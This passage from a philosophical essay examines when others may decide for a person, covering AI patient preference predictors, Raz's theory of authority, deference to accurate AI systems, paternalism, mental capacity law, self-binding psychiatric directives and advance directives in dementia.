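One explanation is that the hospital treats your preferences as if your age, sex and education had produced them, when you formed them for reasons of your own. This resembles the complaint of the rodeo spectator who faces a verdict based only on how many people didn't pay. Sharadin suspects that this isn't a real wrong. If a guest brings wine because his host listens to public radio, and its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, he isn't denying that she has developed her own taste in drinks, though it may sound that way when he explains himself.

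Defenders of the predictors similarly argue that a predictor uses someone's background as a clue to her preferences and doesn't have to assume that it caused them. A daughter does the same when she remembers that most of her mother's friends at church refused ventilators. Defenders add that statistics in court have to overcome a presumption in the defendant's favour, whereas a predictor is meant for cases in which no treatment is clearly better and there is no such presumption. Relatives could also set the prediction aside if they knew something relevant that it left out. In the largest survey of patients on the subject, nearly 80% wanted doctors to use a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, though only 7% wanted doctors to follow it over their family's objections.

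These replies seem right about patients who have left no instructions. They don't explain what is wrong in Sharadin's example, but Enoch's distinction does. Like the doctor who told Bob "I have decided", the hospital treated an instruction as evidence. Sharadin considers whether you might want the hospital to follow your instructions, and he finds it odd to care about that apart from getting the treatment you prefer. But the father who insists on having the salt cares about something very similar, and few people would find him odd. If the complaint is about sovereignty, it would be just as strong had the hospital relied on your diary instead of statistics.

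Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, goes further and denies that predictors serve patients' autonomy, because respecting someone's autonomy is different from giving her the "right" treatment. He argues that if satisfying a patient's likely preferences were enough, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have approved. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, make the related point that a prediction could be right by pure chance. Annoni thinks predictors could still be worth having, because they might honour a patient's unique identity or make decisions easier for her family.

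Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that it doesn't follow that doctors may give the placebo. A competent patient's current choices have "clear priority", and deceiving her undermines them however well the deception fits her values. Doctors should look for other expressions of her autonomy only when she can't choose. They should start with any instructions she has left, then turn to her general values. Earp and colleagues add that if autonomy always required explicit consent at the time, emergency treatment of unconscious patients would violate it too.

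According to Marchegiani, Annoni answered that a preference has to come from "some specific act of self-determination", and that a past inclination isn't enough. The two sides seem to use "autonomy" for different goods. Annoni is mostly right about sovereignty, which no prediction can supply, and Earp and colleagues are right that a prediction can help with non-alienation. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, draws much the same distinction between sovereignty and authenticity. It adds that anyone who finds predictors pointless because they don't give the patient sovereignty should find human surrogates pointless too.

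### Quoting the patient

Marchegiani thinks it is better for the patient's family to read her records themselves. If the records show what she would have wanted, the family doesn't need a prediction. If they don't, a language model will still produce an answer, probably based on what people in general say, and the answer may sound convincingly like her.

In Marchegiani's example, a car crash leaves Alice unconscious and brain-damaged, and if she survives she will be paralysed. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani instead proposes a "Patient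 Preference Retriever", which would search Alice's messages and show her own words on each side, with the date and source of each. Her family and doctors would then decide how to interpret them.

The retriever would let Alice's family see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. But they would also read messages she had deliberately kept from them, and Marchegiani accepts that privacy is a bigger problem for the retriever than for the predictor.

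The argument against prediction is also weaker than it looks, because evidence can be spread over many messages. Alice might never have mentioned life support but have complained for years about needing help, turned down every cautious option her doctors offered, and admired an uncle who stopped his chemotherapy. No single message would settle the question, but someone who knew her well might draw a confident conclusion from all of them together, and a good predictor might too. The predictor would be most useful if it also showed the family which messages it had relied on, but Marchegiani says no current method can reliably trace a trained model's answer to particular messages.

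### When the patient can answer

Alice can't make the decision herself, so a prediction about her doesn't displace any decision of hers. Somebody else has to decide, and the alternatives to using the prediction are a relative's guess or a doctor's view of what would be best for her. If the predictor is more accurate than her relatives, using it gives her a better chance of treatment that fits her own values, which is the part of her autonomy that other people can still protect.

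Bob, the stroke patient who refuses a feeding tube, can answer for himself. Suppose a program estimates a 99% chance that a man with his values would accept the tube. The estimate may be a good reason for the doctor to ask Bob whether he has understood the operation, or whether he has considered something he cares about but hasn't mentioned. But it can't show that he has consented, because the doctor already knows that he hasn't.

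The same is true if nobody has asked him yet and the program correctly predicts that he will say yes. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. You could wrong her by not asking, even if you were certain of her answer.

Predictors also risk changing the preferences of people who, unlike Alice, can still choose. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, points out that developers who reward a system only for accuracy also reward it for making people's preferences easier to predict. A healthy woman who consults a predictor about ventilators may come to want the treatment it predicts, much as someone may come to dislike her job after a trusted adviser tells her she never liked it.

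Whether a person can answer depends partly on how much time there is. The stranger at the bridge may hold the man back because there is no interpreter. Once an interpreter arrives, the stranger should explain the danger and let go, unless he has another justification for holding on. If an unconscious patient needs blood within the hour, her doctors have to rely on what she would have said. But if the treatment can wait until she wakes in the morning, they should wait and ask her, even if they are certain what she will say.

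## Does knowing better give an adviser any authority?

An adviser can't consent on a woman's behalf just because he knows what she would say. But he may have a better argument that doesn't depend on consent. She already has reasons to want a good job, a decent pension and a long life. If she would act on those reasons more successfully by doing as he tells her than by working things out for herself, perhaps that is enough to give him authority over her.

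Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on this idea. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that legitimate authorities serve the people they direct by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

### Authority as a service

The main part of the theory is the "normal justification thesis", which McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes from *The Morality of Freedom*. According to the thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepts the first person's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.

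Someone who accepts a directive as binding lets it replace some of her own reasons instead of adding it to them. Raz also thinks authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. A financial adviser doesn't do this if he recommends whichever fund pays him the most commission.

Helen is saving for retirement and regularly has to choose between two investments. By herself she would pick the better one 55 times in 100, and her adviser would pick it 75 times. Overruling him helps only if he is wrong more than half the times she does it. Suppose she overrules him whenever she has a strong hunch that he is wrong. If she has such hunches on 20 of the 100 decisions and he is right on 12 of them, she gains 8 correct decisions and loses 12, which leaves her with 71. Unless she can pick out occasions when he is more likely to be wrong than right, she should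 treat his instructions as settling the matter.

This argument doesn't require Helen to have hired the adviser, but Raz does require that she be able to know he is better at this than she is. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, compare a lifestyle coach you hired to collect accurate information about you with a stranger who secretly collected the same information. Each gives you an instruction that could change your life. Many people would say that only the coach could have any authority over you. Star and Delmas think Raz can explain this without mentioning the contract, because you have good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger. But on that explanation, the stranger could acquire authority by proving his accuracy, and many people would still object that your life was none of his business.

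### Where deciding matters more than deciding well

Raz adds an "independence condition", which says that an authority's directives bind people only on matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without an authority's help. This fits his ideal of people as part authors of their own lives. Clare's father may know which career would suit her and still have no authority over her choice, if making the choice herself matters more than ending up in the best career.

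Most of the dispute is therefore about which matters the condition exempts.

An adviser's claim to authority is easiest to defend when the choice is between pension funds. Few people express anything about themselves through that choice, so Helen loses very little by leaving it to him. But McBride notes a difference between "If you invest in a pension fund, choose this one" and "Invest in this one." To say the second, an adviser would need to know much more than how funds perform. Helen could spend the money on her son's education, or travel now and retire later. She may also refuse to own shares in tobacco companies, however well they do. So even here, his authority would cover only a small part of what she does with her savings.

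Medical decisions are more mixed. A patient gains nothing by choosing her own dose of antibiotics. But another round of chemotherapy might give a patient four more months and make her ill for two of them, and whether to have it depends on what she wants to do with the time. Bob's feeding tube is a harder case for Raz, because Bob will die if he decides badly, and his doctor lacks authority over the decision only if it matters more for Bob to make it himself than to make it well.

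Raz could also protect Bob by separating authority from the use of force. He says that someone who knocks out and locks up people who have a dangerous disease may be justified, but isn't exercising authority over them. If force can be legitimate without authority, perhaps authority doesn't always permit force. The doctor might then have the authority to tell Bob to have the tube but still not be allowed to operate. But then Bob ought to obey her, which few people who defend his refusal would accept.

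The case for letting people decide for themselves is easiest to make for marriage. Even if 90% of the couples a matchmaker paired were happy 20 years later, most people who are used to choosing their own partners would rather choose for themselves. People also usually want their husband or wife to have chosen them. But the independence condition weighs deciding for oneself against deciding well, so it can favour the adviser if the choice is bad enough. Suppose a woman is about to marry a man who has put two previous wives in hospital. Avoiding him may well matter more than deciding for herself, so her better-informed sister could have authority over whom she marries. Yet most people would call the woman foolish rather than disobedient if she ignored her sister.

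### Foolish or disobedient?

Darwall thinks the normal justification thesis gives reasons of the wrong kind for authority. Blaming an innocent man might calm an angry crowd, but that doesn't make him guilty. Similarly, even if it would be good for Helen to act as though she owed her adviser obedience, it doesn't follow that she owes it.

His counterexample, which McBride quotes, is about his own retirement. He assumes that he would provide for it better by simply following a financial expert's directives, and that he has no sufficient reason to keep the decisions for himself. The thesis then seems to give the expert authority over him. But if he ignores her and loses money, he has been imprudent and hasn't wronged her. He doesn't owe her the apology he might owe someone whose foot he had stepped on.

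McBride points out that this objection doesn't depend on Darwall's own theory, in which authority always includes the standing to hold someone responsible. Raz himself says that people who exercise authority appeal to a duty to obey.

In his 2010 reply, Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but he denied that his thesis implies she does. He held that her authority is epistemic. Once she names the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so she no longer meets the condition. Raz contrasted this with coordination problems. Until there is a rule about which side of the road to drive on, neither side is correct, so drivers need someone to settle the question, and an expert's opinion wouldn't help.

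Under this reply, a better-informed adviser lacks most of the authority they would want. Advisers usually tell people things that are true whether or not the adviser says them, such as how likely a firm is to close, and on these matters Raz grants advisers authority only over what people believe.

The reply also seems incomplete, because the thesis is about who would act better, not who knows more. Helen may know everything her adviser knows about why she should keep her shares when the market falls by 30%, and fully agree with him, but then panic and sell. She would do better if she treated "Don't sell" as an order. So she could meet Raz's condition, but it is still hard to see how she would wrong her adviser by selling.

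Star and Delmas think an adviser can have authority over someone even if she wouldn't wrong him by ignoring his advice. If a man hires a coach to improve his discipline and then ignores the coach's order to get up at 7 a.m., people can criticise him as imprudent without blaming him morally. Star and Delmas suspect that Darwall's examples are persuasive mainly because people rarely know what is best for other adults. They imagine a teacher who knows exactly what is best for her adult student, and whose student has good reason to believe this. They find it natural to call her an authority, though they add that she would often know it was best for him to make his own mistakes. They are even willing to say that a reliable alarm clock could have authority over the person it wakes.

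It may be correct to say that an adviser who knows better has "authority", if this means only that people would do well to follow the advice. A satnav has authority over a driver in this sense, but the driver doesn't have to answer to anyone if he ignores its directions, and nobody gains permission to grab the wheel.

Raz could say that Helen has a duty to keep her shares but doesn't owe it to her adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a right to rule people from the power to impose duties on them, and cites Raz as someone who understands authority as that power. But if Helen doesn't owe this duty to anyone, and only her own money is at stake, the duty is hard to distinguish from a very good reason to take his advice.

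### From expert to boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has authority over others because they know better. He is arguing against the idea, as old as Plato, that the wise should rule. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at knowing which. But he thinks the rest of us can grant that they may well be right and still ask what makes them our bosses. Himma makes the same point against Raz in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

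Raz doesn't make this mistake in its simplest form, because he never treats superior knowledge as enough by itself. For an adviser to have authority over Helen, she has to do better by following the adviser, she has to be able to know this, and the decision has to be one she doesn't particularly need to make for herself. If all three conditions are met and Helen asks what makes the adviser her boss, Raz can point to her own reasons.

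In *What is the problem with authority*, David Owens doubts that an authority's greater wisdom completely removes the sting of being under command. He thinks that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility passes from her to the person who gave it. If Helen takes an adviser's advice and loses money, she has made a bad investment. But if the adviser could command her, the investment would be partly his, made with her savings, and a better return wouldn't change that.

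Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. This is a strong objection to rule by experts, but a weaker one to an adviser whose record Helen has checked for herself, since nobody else has to accept him.

Estlund does think people can come under someone's authority without agreeing to it. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse to put himself under her direction, so refusing doesn't free him from her authority. But the injured need his help, whereas Helen doesn't let anyone down by choosing a worse fund, so it is much harder to argue that she would be wrong to refuse her adviser's orders.

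Authority doesn't always require superior knowledge either. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. People who lose a vote often accept the result while still thinking the majority was wrong.

### Believing an adviser and obeying one

Helen can believe her adviser without obeying him, so even if he can't give her orders, she still has to decide how much weight to give his opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses this question for AI systems that are more accurate than their users.

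One answer applies Raz's idea of pre-emption to belief. If a system reliably outperforms you, its verdict should replace your own reasons for or against a belief. Helen's record supports this, because she did worse by mixing her hunches with her adviser's judgment. Lange instead defends a "total evidence" view, on which you should give the system's verdict a lot of weight but consider it together with whatever else you know.

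Helen would make the same choice under both views for most of her decisions. If her errors and her adviser's are independent, he is right about 71% of the time when they disagree, so she should side with him. But when they agree, they are right about 79% of the time. She can therefore use her own opinion to judge how confident to be, and perhaps how much money to risk. She loses this information if she simply replaces her view with his.

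Her opinion is more useful when she knows something he has missed, such as that she will need the money next year for an operation. Suppose such facts affect 10 of her 100 decisions, and on those she is right 9 times and he is right 4. If she follows her own view on just those 10 and his on the rest, she will be right 80 times instead of 75. So she can do better by weighing her own evidence than by replacing it with his advice, but only if she can tell a relevant fact from a hunch.

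Lange's rule is to defer by default, with four exceptions:

- The question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

The last exception may be the hardest to apply to AI. Lange thinks people will assume that a system with an impressive record has already accounted for what they know, and the system may show none of the hesitation that makes people question a human expert. Lange also worries that doctors who always defer will lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. *Experts or Authorities?* suggests that a person who has properly integrated an AI system into their work can form a "hybrid" expert with it, even though the system isn't an expert by itself.

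Replacing Helen's reasons would still change only what she believes. Even if she let a system settle which fund would grow fastest, she would have to decide whether growth was what she wanted most.

### Guidance nobody can inspect

A human adviser can usually explain his advice, but some algorithms combine so many factors that not even their designers can explain a particular recommendation. Someone who relies on such a system might seem to be no longer fully in control of what she does.

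Marinus Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, argues that this doesn't follow. He distinguishes "knowing conformity", in which people understand what justifies the guidance they follow, from "mere conformity", in which they only know what to do. One child stays away from a hot stove because she understands burns, another because her parents told her to, and neither gets burnt. Similarly, a bank manager may use an algorithm to assess people with too little financial history for an ordinary credit score. If it sorts applications well enough, the bank can make sensible loans to businesses it couldn't otherwise judge, even though the manager can't explain the results.

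Ferreira calls following guidance without understanding the reasons for it a division of deliberative labour. It was common long before algorithms. Most patients can't check their doctors' reasoning, and one court will sometimes accept another's decision without examining the argument for it. Someone who refused all guidance she didn't understand could pursue only the goals she could reach by her own reasoning. Ferreira therefore thinks this kind of conformity often lets people do more than they otherwise could.

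He assumes the process works, and admits that people who don't understand it will struggle to apply its lessons to new cases. They may also not notice when the process relies on the wrong thing. Some algorithms for diagnosing skin cancer treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because rulers appear more often beside cancerous lesions.

Ferreira replies that people who follow a faulty process wouldn't have reached their goal without it either, but the process could still leave them worse off. Helen might earn very little by leaving her savings in a bank account, but she could lose them all by following a faulty investment program. Ferreira grants that a bad process can be worse than none and says it is just as easy to imagine the reverse. Helen therefore needs some way to tell which situation she is in. Lange's exceptions would help, because she can check a program's record,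 or compare it with another program, without knowing how either works.

The argument also applies better to the bank manager than to the loan applicant. The manager chose to use the algorithm and can stop if too many borrowers default. The applicant didn't choose it, and if it wrongly rejects him, he can't find out what to dispute.

Mere conformity works best when people already know what they want and there is more than one way to get it. Ferreira says it isn't enough in education, where the aim is for students to understand the answers as well as get them right. It shouldn't be enough either when part of the aim is to choose for oneself. Under Raz's independence condition, nobody else has authority in those cases. Helen could let a program that nobody can explain choose her funds, as she could let a human adviser, and still be in charge of her retirement. But if she married a man only on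 a program's advice, she couldn't tell him much about why she had chosen him.

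## When may someone be overruled for their own good?

Most people who think a competent adult has the final say over her own life still accept that others may sometimes stop her from harming herself. They would grab a friend about to step into an empty lift shaft, and they don't let toddlers choose their own medicines. In easy cases like these, at least one ground for deferring to the person is missing. The hardest cases involve competent people who know the facts and are still making a mistake.

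### The unsafe bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man who is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty is doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if the harm is possible rather than certain, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should just warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

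Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, points out that a man can want to cross a bridge without wanting to fall off it, so anyone who holds him back does restrict his liberty. A better defence of stopping him is that he thought the bridge was sound, so he hasn't decided to risk his life. He still has the right to make that decision, and others have to respect it once he knows the facts.

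This defence holds without the certainty that Mill requires. Suppose the bridge has an even chance of collapsing and there is no time to warn the man. He doesn't know about the risk, so he hasn't chosen to take it.

Feinberg built a general theory on this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). "Soft paternalism" allows others to interfere with a person's dangerous choices only when those choices aren't voluntary enough, while "hard paternalism" allows interference even when they are. For Feinberg, a perfectly voluntary choice is one that a competent person makes without coercion, manipulation, ignorance, mistake, strong emotion or time pressure. Hardly any choice meets that standard, so he requires only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he sets the threshold higher when the possible harm is greater or can't be undone. For example, a man who is half asleep may choose voluntarily enough to order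 a pizza but not to donate a kidney.

Grill tests this theory with another traveller. She is calm, intelligent and well informed about the condition of the bridge, and she has concluded that it will hold. We have studied the same information more thoroughly and firmly believe that it won't. Grill thinks we should stop her, although her choice is about as voluntary as a choice can be.

Feinberg could say that when death is almost certain, even a small mistake makes a choice insufficiently voluntary. Grill calls this a compromise, because the size of the harm then helps determine whether the traveller's will is protected at all. It also makes it easy for a well-informed adviser to justify overruling her, since he can describe nearly any disagreement as her mistake, and the worse the outcome he predicts, the smaller the mistake he has to find.

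### A patient who refused dialysis

Competence raises a similar problem, because if doctors could judge a patient incompetent on the grounds that she had chosen badly, only patients who agreed with them would have a right to decide. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, therefore forbids them to treat someone as unable to make a decision merely because it is unwise. They must presume that she has capacity, the legal term for competence, and take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't.

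A person has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time. Someone who fails it lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. Others must then act in her best interests.

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (MacDonald, 2015), the judge had to apply this test to a woman he called C. She had always put great value on youth, looks, money and a life that, in her word, "sparkles". After treatment for breast cancer, she lost her relationship, her business and her home. She then tried to kill herself, which badly damaged her kidneys. Two months later, one of her doctors put her kidneys' chance of recovery at 85% to 95%, but she needed dialysis in the meantime. If she stopped it and her kidneys didn't improve, she was likely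 to die within ten days.

C refused to go on. She said that the treatment was painful and exhausting, that she was afraid of needing it for life, and that she didn't want to grow old or lose her looks. The hospital argued that she couldn't weigh her good prognosis, and two experienced psychiatrists agreed, but MacDonald didn't. C had told another doctor, "I know that I could get better", and added that she didn't want to. MacDonald thought she had considered her prognosis and given it no weight, which is different from being unable to weigh it. He also noted that her doctors had often told her the outcome was uncertain. He found the case finely balanced but decided that she had capacity, which meant that the court could not intervene. C had died by April 2016, the date *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another* gives for a further hearing about her family's privacy.

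The doctors may well have been right about her kidneys, but they had no special knowledge of how much she would have valued the years after her recovery. The daughters who knew her best thought her refusal was in character. She had just had the worst year of her life, and might have felt differently a year later. But under English law, her right to refuse depended on whether she could make the decision when she had to make it, not on whether she might later change her mind.

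### Should riskier choices need greater competence?

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989) defends a standard of competence that rises with the risk to the patient. They think any standard has to balance respect for people's decisions against protection from harm, so doctors should demand better reasoning from a patient when a mistake would harm her more.

If riskier decisions require more competence, a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose a man with appendicitis only dimly understands that an operation is safe and that he may die without it. If he agrees to the operation, little can go wrong, so he counts as competent. If he refuses, he may count as incompetent, although he understands just as much. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected to this asymmetry in 1991. A patient needs to understand the same facts to accept as to refuse,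 and a standard that rises only when patients refuse could become a way for doctors to get the answers they want. Wicclair thought a decision should require more ability when it is more difficult, rather than when it is more dangerous.

Buchanan and Brock can reply that a lenient standard harms nobody when the patient agrees to good treatment. That is true, but it is a reason to treat him, and doctors could do so in his best interests without pretending that he had made a competent decision.

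It may be better to require the same ability to reason for every decision, and to check for it more carefully when more is at stake. Suppose an assessor judges capacity correctly in 90% of cases. That may be good enough for a flu jab. For a refusal that will probably be fatal, the hospital could ask for a second, independent assessment. The chance that both assessors are wrong would be 1%, compared with 10% for one assessor alone. If doubt remains, English law favours the patient, because whoever says that he lacks capacity has to prove it.

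Grill finds a related problem in Feinberg's sliding scale, which requires riskier choices to be more voluntary. In a five-person game of Russian roulette, each player runs a fifth of the risk that someone runs in a carefully planned suicide, so the players' choices wouldn't have to be as voluntary. But a choice made after long reflection about whether to go on living seems to deserve more respect than a choice to play a dangerous game. Grill concludes that what matters is the importance of the liberty, which the size of the risk doesn't measure.

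### Helping people decide or deciding for them

A nurse can explain an operation with pictures, or come back in the morning when the patient is less confused. Many disability advocates think this kind of help, known as supported decision-making, should replace surrogates almost entirely. They argue that much incapacity comes from a lack of suitable help, and that deciding for people treats them as inferior or childlike.

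Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to separate supported from surrogate decision-making. Supporters help someone reach a decision and then have to follow it, which makes that person's will structurally decisive. A surrogate, such as the one who refused surgery for Carl, still has to decide whether to do what the person wants. A 2019 law in Victoria, Australia, requires surrogates to give effect to a person's will and preferences unless this would cause serious harm. Barclay counts this as surrogate decision-making because the person's will isn't final.

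Barclay argues that letting a surrogate decide for people with severe or profound lifelong cognitive disabilities sometimes shows them more respect than treating their own choices as final, partly because deferring to those choices can suggest that they matter less than everyone else. Suppose a man who can't understand what an infection is refuses treatment for an abscess in his jaw. If his carers let it spread because he has "decided", they don't seem to care much about what happens to him.

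Barclay's other reason is that supported decision-making can suggest that people with profound disabilities lack rich inner lives. Although the practice credits them with opinions, supporters looking for a decision can miss what a person is actually enjoying. For example, supporters who need a woman's decision about a tenancy might take her smile as agreement when she was smiling at the music.

Advocates can fairly reply that guardians have a long record of ignoring the people they decide for. That is a good reason to offer help first and to keep checking whether someone can decide. But if a supporter has to supply the understanding, the preference and the words, it would be more honest to say that the supporter has made the decision.

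The man with the abscess doesn't have the right to the final say about his treatment, but there are still other reasons to defer to him. When he says his jaw hurts, his word has the same standing as anyone else's about their own pain. Like Carl, he may also benefit from shaping his own life, so his carers should let him choose his clothes, meals and company, even if he sometimes chooses badly.

### Asking others to overrule you

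Some people want others to overrule them later. An extreme case is a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, and Mill gave two reasons for not enforcing it. First, a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses at least bearable, but a slave's staying is not evidence of this, because he can't leave. Second, the reason for letting people do as they choose is concern for their liberty, and someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all of his. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require "that he should be free not to be free".

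The first reason depends on accuracy, so it would no longer apply if someone could prove that the man would be content as a slave for forty years. The second seems too broad, since C's refusal of dialysis also ended all her later choices. A narrower explanation is that a court enforcing the contract would have to send a competent man back to his owner when he wanted to leave. If the court refuses to enforce it, he can still work unpaid for as long as he likes, but his past decision doesn't override his present one.

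In a self-binding directive, someone with an episodic mental illness tells doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast while he listened to the Sirens. If the directive applies only once she has lost capacity, it differs greatly from slavery, because it doesn't override a competent refusal and she can withdraw it when she is well.

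In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a UK survey of people who might use such directives. In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder gave usable answers. One question asked whether it was a good idea for a person to state that she wants others to respect her advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

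The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 respondents. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, such as that a plan might become outdated, and 40% thought that their thinking during an episode could be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed a right to make bad decisions. Another, who was happy and productive when manic, didn't want treatment for mania but expected a psychiatrist to insist on it.

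These figures call for some caution, because fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The question also didn't mention compulsory treatment, so some supporters may have been thinking of a plan to refuse a particular drug. But many supporters knew what compulsion was like, since hospitals had detained 36% of them at least once, compared with 25% of opponents. Even a better survey couldn't settle whether the views people hold when well should prevail when they are ill, because those who answer questions about future episodes are presumably mostly well.

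The hardest practical problem is deciding when a directive should take effect. Suppose a woman's directive asks for treatment once she has slept less than three hours a night for three nights and started spending her savings. When that happens, she can still explain what the drugs do and what she risks without them, but says she would rather enjoy the mania. If her doctors wait until she loses capacity, her savings may be gone. If they treat her now, they overrule a competent refusal because of an earlier decision, which is what made the slavery contract objectionable. Some researchers have proposed directives that apply regardless of capacity, but most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once illness had impaired their ability to decide.

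That assumption also fits recent proposals and law. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the arguments in 50 articles. The researchers want trials of directives that depend on capacity, with safeguards such as independent review (King's College London, *a systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*). In England and Wales, a new Mental Health Act received royal assent on 18 December 2025 (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). The Act's section on "advance choice documents", under the heading *Help and information for patients*, covers written statements of what people decide, want or feel about their future psychiatric care, for use if they lack capacity at the time. Health authorities will have to arrange help with writing them, though Camden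 Council doesn't expect substantial changes under the Act before 2027 (*Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*).

### When the earlier self won't come back

Someone who recovers from a manic episode can thank her doctors or complain about them, and rewrite her directive, but someone with advanced dementia can't. *Advance Directives* describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read through a mystery novel in no apparent order, and Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after getting dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to decide whether to give her antibiotics.

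Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he holds that even someone with the most serious dementia is still the same person, and he admits that many of his conclusions would fail if this were wrong. He therefore thinks Margo exercised her right to decide about her own life when she signed. He also argues that following the document is in her interests. People have "experiential interests" in enjoying themselves and "critical interests" in whatever makes their lives genuinely better, such as achievements or close relationships. Margo can still enjoy her days, but Dworkin thinks she no longer has a view of what makes her life good as a whole, so her earlier view still determines her critical interests.

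In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. Elsewhere, she argues that privacy and dignity may no longer affect the well-being of people who can't care about them anymore.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's argument but thinks he expects too much of patients. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still say what is good about something and feel proud or ashamed of how they act. They have values even if they can't assess their lives as a whole, and Jaworska thinks these values should count just as they would for anyone else whose values had changed. She later argued that it is enough for a patient to still care about things.

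Andrew Franklin-Hall considers less dramatic cases in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2024). Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, has been happily giving family heirlooms to her neighbours, though keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. Franklin-Hall's test is whether she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, he thinks she has changed her mind; otherwise, her old wish still bears on what is good for her, as does the pleasure she now takes in giving.

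This seems right. A man who gives away his stamps because collecting now seems silly to him has changed his mind, but a man who no longer knows what stamps are hasn't. The test may be hard to apply to Ms Bell, who jokes and changes the subject when her daughter raises the matter, since she could be doing so in either case. But her daughter can compromise, for instance by putting away a few of the most precious things and letting her mother give away the rest.

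Margo's doctors can't compromise in this way. Dworkin's argument about her right to decide is good, because people often settle what will happen when they can no longer speak for themselves, as they do when they write wills. But unlike Bob, Margo can't reaffirm her refusal when she faces its consequences, and people who sign advance directives have to imagine a condition they have never been in. Her doctors therefore have a strong reason to follow her instructions if she wrote that she wanted no treatment even if she was cheerful and in no pain, because she foresaw this situation. They have a much weaker reason if she wrote only that she would hate to end up "like that".

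What Margo does now matters too. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to run their present lives, because of the "sense of liberty" this gives them. If Margo asked for the tablets, her doctors could follow her past request only by refusing her present one, which is much harder to justify than not offering the tablets.

### The man with the antifreeze

When a competent adult who knows the facts makes a bad decision, all the grounds for deference are present. Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that governments should often overrule people even then. She imagines sitting next to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he didn't believe her warning, she would pull his arm away from his mouth, and she thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same. People make errors that damage their own goals, and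 telling them the facts often doesn't help. Most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, for example, but they keep smoking. Conly would ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and make people save more for retirement.

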